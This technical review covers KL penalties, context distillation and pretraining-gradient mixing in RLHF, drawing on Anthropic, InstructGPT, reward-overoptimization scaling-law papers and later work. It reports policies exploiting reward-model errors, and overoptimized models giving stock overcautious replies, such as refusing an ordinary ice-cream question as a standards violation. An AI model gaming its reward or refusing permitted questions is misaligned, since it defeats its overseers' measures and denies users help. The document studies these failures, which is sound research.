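Anthropic derived its reference model from a prompt. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) used a prompt of fourteen conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. A pretrained model given these conversations tends to continue in the same manner. But the prompt takes up part of the limited amount of text a model can process at once, and it uses memory and computing time whenever the model runs.

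Fine-tuning the model on the fourteen conversations would train it to predict text that resembles them, whereas a prompt makes it predict the text that would come after them. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with the list of numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts that 64 comes next. A model fine-tuned on the list does not predict that a new text will open with 64, although it continues the count if the text starts counting.

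Context distillation trains a model to predict without the prompt what it would have predicted with it. Write C for the prompt, X for a passage of other text, p₀ for the original model and p_θ for the model under training. The loss is

$$L(\theta)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(X|C),\,p_\theta(X)\big).$$

This KL divergence takes the two models in the opposite order from the RLHF penalty. It averages over the prompted model's predictions, so the loss is large where the new model gives little probability to something the prompted model would write.

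*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic did this for a later assistant. Half the passages came from pretraining data and half from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. In the Stack Exchange passages, the question was presented as the human's message and a top-rated answer as the assistant's.

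The researchers placed the prompt before each passage, ran a pretrained model with 52 billion parameters over the text, and stored the 50 most likely tokens at each position with their probabilities. They then trained models of every size to match these stored predictions without the prompt, grouping all other tokens into a 51st category. They used 350 million tokens in total. The loss of the 52-billion-parameter model fell very low because it was learning to reproduce its own predictions.

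Distillation seems to have reduced quality slightly. Contractors who chatted with both versions preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues treat as weak evidence of a loss.

Bai and colleagues started their policies from context-distilled models and used those same models as the reference for the KL penalty. They skipped the initial training on human-written demonstrations that Stiennon and colleagues had used. Their reference model was in effect a pretrained model prompted with fourteen exemplary conversations.

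None of those conversations shows the assistant refusing a harmful request. The distilled models still did better on a harmlessness test than models without the prompt, but the final assistant had to learn most of what it knew about refusing from preference training. A strong penalty for departing from the reference model might have made refusing harder to learn. Bai and colleagues do not mention this problem, but their penalty was far too weak to cause it.

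### A penalty that may not have been needed

Bai and colleagues set the KL coefficient to 0.001. They included the penalty because earlier work, such as Stiennon and colleagues', had done so, but they said it probably had very little effect during most of training and "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

The size of the penalty supports their view that it had little effect. Their reward was also on a log-odds scale, and the KL divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so with a coefficient of 0.001 the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points. A difference of 0.1 points between two responses corresponds to a predicted preference of 52.5% against 47.5%.

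Other settings must have done more to limit the policy's movement. The learning rate was one-hundredth of the pretraining rate, PPO clipped its updates at the usual 0.2, and Bai and colleagues ended the runs after a limited number of samples. They did not test which of these mattered most.

They tested how far they could trust the reward model with almost no penalty in place. They split their comparison data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained policies against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two scores agreed closely for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the held-out one, a sign that the policy had started to exploit errors specific to the training reward model. Larger reward models were more robust to this.

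The test can't detect errors the two reward models share, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. Both learned from the same crowdworkers' choices, so if the workers tended to favor a bad habit, both would reward it.

Earlier in the project, Bai and colleagues had seen overoptimization that still produced fluent text. Many policies gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A cautious stock reply is easy to learn and earns a high harmlessness score. They partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and did not report trying a larger KL coefficient.

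### Reward and the square root of the KL divergence

Bai and colleagues observed that, for much of training, the reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Doubling the gain in score therefore required about four times the KL divergence.

They explain this with a short argument about small changes. Write π₀ for the starting policy and let the new policy be

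$$\pi(y)=\pi_0(y)\,\big(1+\varepsilon\,g(y)\big),$$

where g gives the direction of the change, with an average of zero under π₀, and ε gives its size. The average reward changes by ε times the average of g(y)r(y), which is proportional to ε. The KL divergence is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_0)\approx\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[g(y)^2\big],$$

which is proportional to ε². The term proportional to ε vanishes because the divergence has its minimum, zero, where the two policies agree. The reward has no such minimum or maximum at the starting point, since nobody had optimised π₀ for reward. So the gain is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence as long as the changes are small and keep the same direction.

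Bai and colleagues took the straight line as a sign that most of their training stayed within this range of small changes. They also conjectured that the straight part of the curve might be where training only concentrates the model on some of its existing behaviours, and that the curve would bend away from the line when the model learned new skills. If so, RLHF in this period mostly selected among behaviours the model had already learned by imitation.

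Large changes can also produce this line, so it is weaker evidence than it appears. For the normally distributed scores in the earlier illustration, the optimal policy's gain is exactly the square root of twice its KL divergence, however far the policy moves.

The square-root relation also shows why the choice of β matters so much. Suppose the gain in reward is s times the square root of the divergence K. The penalised reward is then

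$$s\sqrt{K}-\beta K,$$

which is highest at K = s²/(4β²). Halving β makes the best divergence four times as large. With s = 0.5, a coefficient of 0.05 puts it at 25 nats, and a coefficient of 0.001 puts it at 62,500. A run with Anthropic's coefficient would end for some other reason long before the penalty could stop it.

### Why coefficients from different papers are not comparable

Two other systems also used a KL penalty. *WebGPT* (2021) describes an OpenAI model that answers questions using a text-based web browser. OpenAI used the penalty to limit overoptimization. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) introduces Sparrow, a dialogue agent from DeepMind, which used the penalty to try to prevent collapse onto a single high-reward reply.

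| System | Reference model | β | Scale of the reward | Length of a response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | SFT model trained on posters' own summaries | 0.05 | Log-odds | Under 48 tokens | Stiennon and colleagues |
| WebGPT | SFT model trained on people's browsing and answers | 0.02 | Log-odds | A whole browsing session and an answer | *WebGPT* |
| Anthropic's assistant | Context-distilled model | 0.001 | Log-odds | Up to 32 or 128 tokens | Bai and colleagues |
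| Sparrow | "Teacher" model, apparently pretrained Chinchilla | No value in the main description of training | Rescaled during training | One message | *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* |

Sparrow seems to be an exception to the trend. Its policy started from an SFT model, but a diagram in the paper labels the layers of the teacher, its reference model, as those of Chinchilla, DeepMind's pretrained language model. If the diagram is accurate, the penalty pulled the policy back toward a model that had not been trained on the dialogue data.

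The values of β span a factor of 50, but the penalties may differ in strength by more or less than that, because the effect of a coefficient depends on the scale of the reward. For example, Ziegler and colleagues used a β of 0.03 for Reddit summaries with reward scores that had a standard deviation of 1, so it is in different units from Stiennon and colleagues' 0.05.

Reward scores can differ in spread even when two reward models both use a log-odds scale. When labelers often disagree, a reward model learns to predict preferences close to 50%, so its scores lie close together. The same β is then a heavier penalty relative to the differences in score between responses.

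Sparrow's pipeline divided each type of reward by a running standard deviation. If the scores of a policy's responses become more similar during training, the standard deviation shrinks, and each point of the original score counts for more relative to the penalty.

Response length matters when comparing values of β, as it did for the controller's targets. One point of reward offsets 20 nats of KL divergence in Stiennon and colleagues' setup and 1,000 nats in Bai and colleagues', a ratio of 50. For responses at the respective length limits of 48 and 128 tokens, these amounts equal 0.42 and 7.8 nats per token, a ratio of about 19.

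A policy can also avoid the penalty by shortening its responses. *SALSA* (2024) replaces the usual reference with a "soup", a model made by averaging the parameters of two SFT models. With this reference and a high KL coefficient, responses shrank toward zero length, since an empty response had no divergence to penalise.

The SALSA experiments also show that the right β depends on the reference model. Ordinary PPO with a single SFT model as the reference worked best at 0.2. At 0.01 the penalty was far too weak, and the model produced gibberish. Yet the researchers used 0.01 for their main runs, in which the averaged model was the reference.

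### The "gold" reward model

Stiennon and colleagues had shown that human ratings eventually fall as a model is optimized further against a reward model, but measuring the whole curve would have taken very many human judgments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the humans with another reward model, which had six billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. The paper called this the "gold" reward model and treated its score as the true quality of a response.

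The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as better. The researchers set aside a tenth of these pairs and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a proxy and tracked the gold score throughout training, since the gold model could easily score any number of responses.

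For reinforcement learning, the gold score rose and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, which was an SFT model. The curve that fitted best was

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the data. Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but their β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. The first term, ad, is the square-root relation that Bai and colleagues had found for reward-model scores. The second term is the loss from overoptimization, which eventually outweighs the gain.

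Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at

$$d=e^{a/b-1},$$

where the gold score is b times d. The score falls back to its starting value when d is e times as large, or when the KL divergence is e², about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

The peak's location is very sensitive to b. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 20 nats. If b falls to 0.35, the peak moves to 41 nats and is about 25% higher. Gao and colleagues found that a was nearly the same for proxies of all sizes and that b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A larger reward model therefore lets a policy move much further before quality declines. They note that the formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope becomes infinite.

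The amount of comparison data also mattered. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance. Policy size had little effect on where quality peaked, as policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, although the larger one improved less.

Best-of-N sampling followed a different formula, d(a − bd), with its own constants. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, then used it to successfully predict results for N up to 60,000. PPO used far more KL than best-of-N for the same change in gold score, as Stiennon and colleagues had found with human judges. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods.

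### Does the penalty improve quality or only stop training sooner?

Gao and colleagues ran nearly all their reinforcement learning experiments without a KL penalty. In a separate set of runs, they varied the KL coefficient and kept the sizes of the policy and reward model fixed. When they plotted the gold score against the KL divergence, the runs followed the same curve, but penalised runs stopped at a smaller divergence. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold score as ending training early.

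The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence. This fits the theory, since the optimal penalised policy has the highest proxy reward available at its KL divergence. But the gold score did not measurably improve, so the gap between the two scores widened.

This result undercuts the hope that the penalty would steer a policy toward better responses at the same distance from the reference model. Developers who remove the penalty still need another way to stop training before quality falls. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so training for twice as long produced about four times the divergence.

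With early stopping, developers can save copies of the policy during a single unpenalised run and compare them at a range of KL divergences, whereas testing several values of β requires several complete runs. *WebGPT* reports that early stopping had already replaced tuning the coefficient to some extent in 2021. Its developers kept β at 0.02 but also chose when to stop each run, partly on the basis of human ratings. The runs stopped at a KL divergence of 6.8 to about 12 nats, depending on the size of the model.

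Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be particularly sensitive to PPO's settings, most of which they left at default values. PPO's limit on each update also slowed the growth of the KL divergence from the starting policy. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, though they do not know why. Their runs without a KL penalty therefore still had PPO's limit on each update.

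The gold model is also an imperfect substitute for people. It came from the same family of language models as the proxies and may share errors with them that human judges would notice. The experiment also leaves out any gap between what labelers choose and what they want.

Human ratings from InstructGPT look less favourable to removing the penalty. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), penalty coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, because a policy trained for a fixed time without a penalty may have gone past the peak.

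### Later evidence

A sweep in *SuperHF* (2023) is harder to explain as early stopping. The paper tested ten KL coefficients and kept every other RLHF setting fixed. The average reward at the end of training was −2.86 with no penalty, −1.85 at a coefficient of 0.2, and −2.13 at 0.4. The paper attributes the low scores at small coefficients to unstable training. The penalty seems to have helped the policy learn as well as limiting how far it moved from the reference model. However, the fixed settings came from the paper's best RLHF run, so they may have suited some coefficients better than others.

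The paper's own method, also called SuperHF, replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training. Without a KL penalty, it produced another case of fluent overoptimization. When asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, the model answered that the conversation violated community standards and could not continue. It gave this reply, or a close variant, to almost every question designed to provoke harmful output and to some ordinary questions.

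Later researchers have confirmed the rise and fall in quality more clearly than the result about the penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve when GPT-4's judgments replaced the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes their study as its closest empirical predecessor.

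No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly tested the claim that a KL penalty does no more than stop training early. Such a test would compare penalised and unpenalised policies at the same KL divergence, using human ratings or another measure the policies were not trained on.

Recent papers differ on whether to penalize a model for moving away from the reference model. *SpeakRL* (2025), which trains a model to ask clarifying questions, drops the penalty and reports that training remained stable and converged faster. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) uses PPO with clipping but no penalty for moving away from the SFT model. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) keeps the penalty, with a fixed coefficient of 0.01 and the initial checkpoint as the reference model.

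## Pretraining gradients in InstructGPT

A KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model only on the prompts used in preference training, so the policy can stay close to the reference model on those prompts and still get worse at other tasks. OpenAI's researchers saw this problem in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow written instructions. PPO with a KL penalty made labelers like the model's answers more but lowered its scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation.

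*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* calls this loss an "alignment tax". The researchers wanted to avoid it because it gives people a reason to choose more capable but unaligned models. To reduce the tax, they added a second anchor by training the policy to predict text from GPT-3's pretraining data while PPO trained it on customers' prompts. They called the combination PPO-ptx, and most of the models they call InstructGPT were trained this way. They also trained versions without the pretraining text, which this report calls plain PPO.

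### One update with two gradients

PPO-ptx maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\pi(z)\big].$$

The first part is the penalised reward from earlier pipelines, where x is a customer's prompt and y is the policy's response. The KL coefficient β was 0.02. In the second part, z is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data, and π(z) is the probability the policy gives to the whole passage. The pretraining coefficient γ sets this part's weight and is 0 in plain PPO.

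The second part is ordinary next-token training. It needs no sampled response and no reward model, and PPO's clipping does not apply to it.

A run consisted of 256,000 episodes, each with one prompt and one response. There were only about 31,000 different prompts, so each came up about eight times. The researchers collected 512 episodes at a time, divided them into eight minibatches of 64, and used each minibatch once. Each minibatch led to one update:

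1. The training program calculates the PPO gradient from the 64 responses, using their reward-model scores and KL penalties.
2. It calculates the next-token gradient on passages drawn at random from GPT-3's pretraining data. The researchers used eight passages per episode, or 512 per minibatch.
3. It multiplies the next-token gradient by γ = 27.8 and adds the result to the PPO gradient.
4. The optimizer, Adam, changes the policy's parameters according to the sum.

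A full run had about 4,000 updates and used about two million pretraining passages. Each update adds the PPO and pretraining gradients before changing any parameters, so the gradients partly cancel wherever they would move a parameter in opposite directions.

The effect of setting γ to 27.8 depends on the size of the pretraining gradient relative to the PPO gradient. Adam adjusts for the gradient's overall size, so doubling both would leave the update almost the same. Their relative size also depends on how the program averages each loss over tokens and passages, so γ is hard to compare between projects.

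The researchers chose eight passages per episode as a compromise. With four, the policy's loss on pretraining text often rose during training, which the extra term was supposed to prevent. Using 32 led to better human ratings in preliminary experiments, but training took several times as long. Training with eight took twice as long as plain PPO.

Using more passages makes the estimate of the pretraining gradient less noisy, but it does not increase the weight of the pretraining term if γ stays the same. This noise matters because γ multiplies it along with the rest of the estimate. The noise falls with the square root of the number of passages averaged, so going from four passages to eight cuts it by about 29%, and going from eight to 32 halves it.

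Training the largest PPO-ptx model, which had 175 billion parameters, took 60 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, about 60 times as much.

A rough estimate suggests that most of the 60 petaflop/s-days went into training on the pretraining passages. If each passage filled the model's context of about 2,000 tokens, the two million passages contained about four billion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training on them would take about 50 petaflop/s-days. The training time could still have only doubled, because sampling responses one token at a time takes a long time relative to the number of operations involved.

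### The model that training started from

The reference model, which the paper writes as π^SFT, is easy to confuse with the SFT baseline in the paper's results, but they are different models. The baseline went through the human-written demonstrations 16 times. Its loss on held-out demonstrations got worse after the first pass, but the researchers kept training because its reward-model scores and human ratings continued to improve.

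For reinforcement learning, the InstructGPT researchers trained separate models for only two passes and mixed in 10% pretraining data. These models served as both the starting policies and the reference models for the KL penalty. The researchers also tried one pass, and mixtures with 0% or 50% pretraining data. Only the 10% mixture stood out in human ratings, although they thought the final results were not very sensitive to the choice.

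Pretraining text was therefore used twice, first in training the reference model for the penalty and again during PPO. Plain PPO also started from a model trained on the 10% mixture, so its alignment tax arose even though the earlier fine-tuning had included some pretraining text. Because this starting model was separate from the published SFT model, the difference between the published SFT and PPO scores does not measure the effect of PPO alone.

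### How the two anchors differ

The pretraining term is also a KL divergence in disguise. Write q for the distribution of pretraining text. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log q(z)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log\pi(z)\big].$$

The first average depends only on the text, so training the policy can't change it. Raising the second average, as PPO-ptx does, is therefore the same as lowering the KL divergence from the pretraining text to the policy. The KL penalty lowers KL(π, ρ), which has the policy as its first argument instead of its second.

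The order of the distributions in the KL divergence determines which changes make it large. Suppose training changes the probability that a model writes a certain kind of text, such as French. The table gives the KL divergence in both orders, in nats, assuming the relative probabilities of all other outputs stay the same. Both columns use the same original model to make them comparable, although InstructGPT's two anchors had different targets.

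| Change in the probability of the text | KL(policy, original) | KL(original, policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 10% to 0.001% | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| Falls from 10% to 0.00000001% | 0.11 | 1.98 |
| Rises from 0.001% to 10% | 0.83 | 0.11 |

Dropping a tenth of the original output adds at most 0.11 nats of divergence in the KL penalty's order, which lowers the reward by about 0.002 points at InstructGPT's β of 0.02. In the pretraining term's order, the divergence keeps growing as the probability of that output falls. The KL penalty is stricter only in the last row, where the policy starts to produce something that was very rare.

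The KL penalty and the pretraining gradients also apply to different text, which probably matters more than the order. The KL penalty applies to the policy's own answers to customers' prompts. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, and only 2.6% of the prompts that labelers sorted by type were questions to be answered from a supplied text. A policy that got worse at French or reading comprehension would seldom show it on these prompts.

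Pretraining text covers far more subjects and languages than customer prompts do. If PPO damages the policy's ability to predict a French page or a table of population figures, the loss on such passages rises and the pretraining gradient counteracts the damage. The policy has to keep whatever it needs to predict this text well, whether or not customers ask for it.

Pretraining text rarely contains an instruction followed by the kind of answer that a reward model scores too highly. A policy could reply to customers with gibberish and still predict web pages well, because a language model can behave differently depending on the text before it. The pretraining term therefore offers little direct protection against overoptimization. It may offer some indirect protection because both kinds of behaviour depend on the same parameters, but this is not guaranteed.

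A policy trained with the pretraining mix can still behave differently from GPT-3 on instructions, as one printed sample shows. The researchers asked the 175-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model, in Swedish, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. It wrote the story in English, with only the word for "frog" in Swedish. GPT-3 stayed in Swedish but produced a series of unrelated writing exercises instead of a story. The researchers chose the prompt to illustrate instruction-following in other languages. They noticed that InstructGPT often answered in English when the instruction was in another language, even though it had also trained on text that continues in its own language.

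### The size of the tax

The researchers used two benchmarks, SQuADv2 and DROP, to choose the pretraining coefficient. Both consist of questions about passages. SQuADv2 includes questions that the passage does not answer, to which the model should reply "Not in background". DROP requires simple reasoning, such as finding the second-largest age group in a list of percentages. The score for both is F1, which measures how many words the model's answer shares with the expected one. For translation from French into English, the score is BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

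A "zero-shot" prompt contains only the task, while a "few-shot" prompt also contains worked examples. The results for the 175-billion-parameter models were as follows.

| Test | GPT-3 | Plain PPO | PPO-ptx | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 | All |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 | 74% |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 | 15% |
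| French to English, zero-shot | 38.92 | 24.16 | 34.28 | 69% |

Plain PPO scored about a quarter lower than GPT-3 on few-shot SQuADv2 and more than half lower on zero-shot DROP. Mixing in pretraining gradients eliminated the loss on SQuADv2 but hardly reduced the loss on DROP. The improvement on translation is stronger evidence for the method than the improvement on SQuADv2, because the researchers had not used translation to choose γ. PPO-ptx also beat GPT-3 on few-shot HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a short description, by 82.0% to 79.1%.

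Although preference training lowered some scores, it raised the score on RTE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether one statement follows from another. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 61.4%, plain PPO scored 71.1%, and PPO-ptx scored 76.5%.

The mix appears less successful in the smaller models. With worked examples, it raised the six-billion-parameter model's SQuADv2 score from 52.34 to 63.78, above GPT-3's 62.33. Without examples, plain PPO scored 47.42 and PPO-ptx 47.23, while GPT-3 of the same size scored 58.66. The 1.3-billion-parameter model also recovered substantially with examples but hardly at all without them.

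This difference may come from the form of the prompts. A few-shot prompt, with several questions each followed by a short answer, resembles patterns that a model learns to continue from web text. A zero-shot prompt, with only an instruction and a task, looks more like a customer's request, the kind of prompt on which PPO has changed the policy most. The results for the largest model fit this explanation less well, since mixing in pretraining gradients recovered much of the performance it had lost on zero-shot translation.

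Part of the apparent tax may also come from a change in how the models phrase their answers. Suppose the expected answer is "25 to 44" and the model writes "The age group 25 to 44 had the second most people". The answer is correct, but only three of its nine words match, not counting articles, so its F1 score is 50 out of 100. A model trained to be a helpful assistant could easily lose points this way when it has no examples of the expected form.

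The SFT baseline supports this explanation for DROP. It scored only 15.79 without examples, far below GPT-3, but 35.85 with four worked passages, slightly above GPT-3. It could still do the task but needed examples to give the expected kind of answer. Plain PPO still trailed GPT-3 by 7.5 points with examples, so the form of its answers does not explain its whole loss. Wording cannot explain much of the loss on translation, because 15 example translations raised plain PPO's score only from 24.16 to 26.58, while GPT-3 reached 39.93.

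Adding the pretraining mix did not change labelers' preferences much on prompts written for InstructGPT. On prompts that customers had originally sent to GPT-3, PPO-ptx did slightly worse than plain PPO at the larger model sizes. Labelers still preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### Why a larger KL penalty was not enough

Raising β, a simpler method, did not eliminate the tax, even though a policy identical to GPT-3 would have none. The researchers tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with γ set to zero and the pretrained GPT-3 model as the reference. They tried values of β up to 2.0, 100 times their default. The reward-model score on held-out prompts fell sharply, yet the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP did not fully recover at any of these values. Using the model from which PPO started as the reference gave similar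 results.

A β of 2.0 is very strict, since it subtracts a full point of reward for every half nat the policy moves from the reference model. By the earlier estimate for normally distributed scores, the best policy at this β would be only 0.125 nats from GPT-3.

But this applies only to answers to customers' prompts. Supervised fine-tuning had also moved the policy's starting model away from GPT-3, so in this experiment the penalty had to undo that change. PPO may not have run long enough to reverse it fully, and returning to GPT-3's behaviour on customers' prompts would not necessarily restore the policy's reading comprehension.

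Raising γ worked much better. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, any value of 20 or more recovered the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, and 27.8 seemed to work well for models of every size. A larger γ lowered the reward-model score but hardly changed the human ratings, so the lost reward seems to have reflected little that people valued.

The researchers concluded that training on pretraining data was critical for keeping GPT-3's abilities. Their comparison supports choosing PPO-ptx over a larger KL penalty, but the two methods differ in several ways. The pretraining term applies to different text, uses the opposite direction of KL divergence, and updates the parameters through a direct gradient instead of a reward for sampled answers. A KL penalty calculated on pretraining passages, with GPT-3 as the reference, would show how much of the benefit came from the text alone.

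In the InstructGPT experiments, the pretraining mix and the KL penalty could not replace each other. Human ratings were poor without a KL penalty, even in runs that included the mix.

Mixing in pretraining gradients also made training less sensitive to the learning rate. For the two smaller model sizes, the researchers tried learning rates from 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ to ten times that value, and all plain PPO runs above about 8 × 10⁻⁶ diverged. The paper does not explain why PPO-ptx was more stable, but the steady gradient from ordinary text may have limited the damage when PPO's noisier gradient pushed the policy in a bad direction.

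Even PPO-ptx only slowed the decline in benchmark scores. When the researchers trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, to 512,000 episodes, using three random seeds, it began above GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and DROP and ended slightly below it. The model's early lead suggests that, at this size, reinforcement learning caused the decline, not the supervised training before it.

### Truthfulness, bias and the return of old habits

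Pretraining text contains human errors as well as human knowledge, and the pretraining term rewards the policy for predicting both. The likely effect can be seen in results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. OpenAI's researchers used three prompts. The first gave six sample questions with answers, the second told the model to ignore common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, and the third combined the two. The table gives the share of the 175-billion-parameter models' answers that specially trained models judged both true and informative.

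| Prompt | GPT-3 | Plain PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample questions and answers | 25.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| Instruction | 22.6% | 38.2% | 49.4% |
| Both | 24.2% | 58.8% | 31.5% |

PPO-ptx did worse than plain PPO with two of the three prompts, and the combined prompt removed most of its advantage over GPT-3. It did better with the instruction alone, apparently because plain PPO declined to answer more often. If truthful but uninformative answers also count, plain PPO did better with that prompt too, by 87.9% to 81.5%.

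The drop was greater for small models. When the prompt included sample questions and answers, the 1.3-billion-parameter plain PPO model gave true and informative answers 52.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% for PPO-ptx. In the human evaluation, PPO-ptx was slightly worse than GPT-3 at this size. A small model may have less capacity to keep the patterns it learned from web text separate from its behaviour as an assistant.

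The exact size of these gaps is uncertain. In their acknowledgements, the researchers thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, for pointing out that the automatic scores exaggerated the PPO models' gains. The same scores could also overstate the loss from the pretraining mix.

On the bias benchmarks, however, mixing in pretraining gradients undid a change that had worsened plain PPO's scores. Winogender and CrowS-Pairs consist of pairs of sentences that differ in a detail such as a mechanic's gender. The researchers calculated how evenly each model divided its probability between the two sentences. An even split gives an entropy of 1 bit, the best possible score, and putting all the probability on one sentence gives 0.

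Without any instruction, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 0.735 bits on Winogender, compared with 0.618 for plain PPO and 0.737 for PPO-ptx. On CrowS-Pairs, they scored 0.410, 0.326 and 0.413, respectively. At all three model sizes, PPO-ptx scored within about 0.01 bits of GPT-3 on both tests.

The pretraining term should produce this close match, since the test measures the probabilities of ordinary sentences and GPT-3's pretraining data is full of them. PPO-ptx no longer matched GPT-3 when the researchers added an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased. It scored 0.696 on Winogender against GPT-3's 0.796, and 0.243 on CrowS-Pairs against 0.362.

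The entropy score is a rough measure of bias, because it does not distinguish between stereotypes and their opposites. A model that always made the mechanic a woman would score 0, the same as one that always made the mechanic a man. The researchers suspected that models given an instruction were more certain of their choices, whether or not those choices were stereotyped.

The InstructGPT researchers also warned that mixing in pretraining data could make undesirable behaviour more likely if the data contained it. Their toxicity tests gave little sign of this. Without an instruction, the 175-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model scored 0.234 on an automatic measure of toxicity, compared with 0.228 for plain PPO and 0.231 for GPT-3. With an instruction to be respectful, PPO-ptx was slightly less toxic than plain PPO. They still suggested removing toxic text from the pretraining mix, or adding synthetic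 instructions to it.

The pretraining term pulls the policy toward everything in the pretraining data. If that data were filtered, the term would pull the policy toward only the parts the designers wanted to keep. But a filter may also remove text that supports useful abilities, and benchmarks would reveal this only if they tested those abilities.

### Later use of the pretraining mix

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), Zheng, Dou and colleagues also added a pretraining loss to PPO. They tested a Chinese model on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects. PPO lowered the model's score even with a KL penalty, and adding the pretraining loss reduced the decline. The paper is inconsistent about whether its main method, PPO-max, includes this loss. The text describes it as included, but the C-Eval chart shows PPO-max and PPO-ptx as separate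 methods.

Alibaba used what it called a "pretrained gradient" and a KL coefficient of 0.04 for its Qwen models. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains that the gradient worked only with far more pretraining data than PPO data. The policy learned less from the reward model if the gradient's coefficient was too large, and the alignment tax hardly changed if it was too small.

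The Qwen researchers also found that, with their reward model, the KL penalty alone was enough to prevent the alignment tax on tests outside code and mathematics, such as common-sense knowledge and reading comprehension. They do not give scores for the comparison. Their finding conflicts with the InstructGPT results, where reading comprehension was one of the clearest losses. The two projects used different base models, data and reward models, and these differences may affect the size of the tax as much as the method used to keep the model close to the reference.

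A year later, *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) described a much lighter version of the method, which it credited to InstructGPT. It used a pretraining coefficient of 0.5, a KL coefficient of 0.01, and about half as much pretraining data as PPO data. InstructGPT had used eight pretraining passages per episode, so InternLM2's proportion was about one-sixteenth as large if both projects counted examples in the same way. Such a small proportion is hard to reconcile with Qwen's finding that the method needs much more pretraining data than PPO data. The InternLM2 developers said they included the pretraining loss to counter catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities during further training.

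Later experiments conflict on how much a KL constraint can reduce forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared dozens of models trained with reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, and found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting for the same gain on a new task. Across both methods, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against KL divergence. If this holds for preference training, a policy with a small enough divergence should need less pretraining text to avoid forgetting.

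But a quantity that predicts well may not work well as a constraint. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained two language models on worked mathematics problems, with and without a KL penalty. On an instruction-following test, one model's score fell from 73.9% to 54.4% without the penalty and to 55.4% with it. The other's fell from 78.1% to 33.5% without it and to 34.2% with it. These models learned from fixed examples rather than human preferences, but the result resembles InstructGPT's in that a penalty applied during training on one kind of task did little to preserve performance on another.

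Newer pipelines also used the pretraining mix. In *Kimi K2* (2025), the Chinese developer Moonshot AI introduced a large model trained partly by reinforcement learning in real and synthetic environments. According to an online summary, also titled *kimi K2*, this stage included a "PTX loss" to preserve knowledge from pretraining. Much of the reward came from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, whereas InstructGPT's reward came from a model trained on human preferences.

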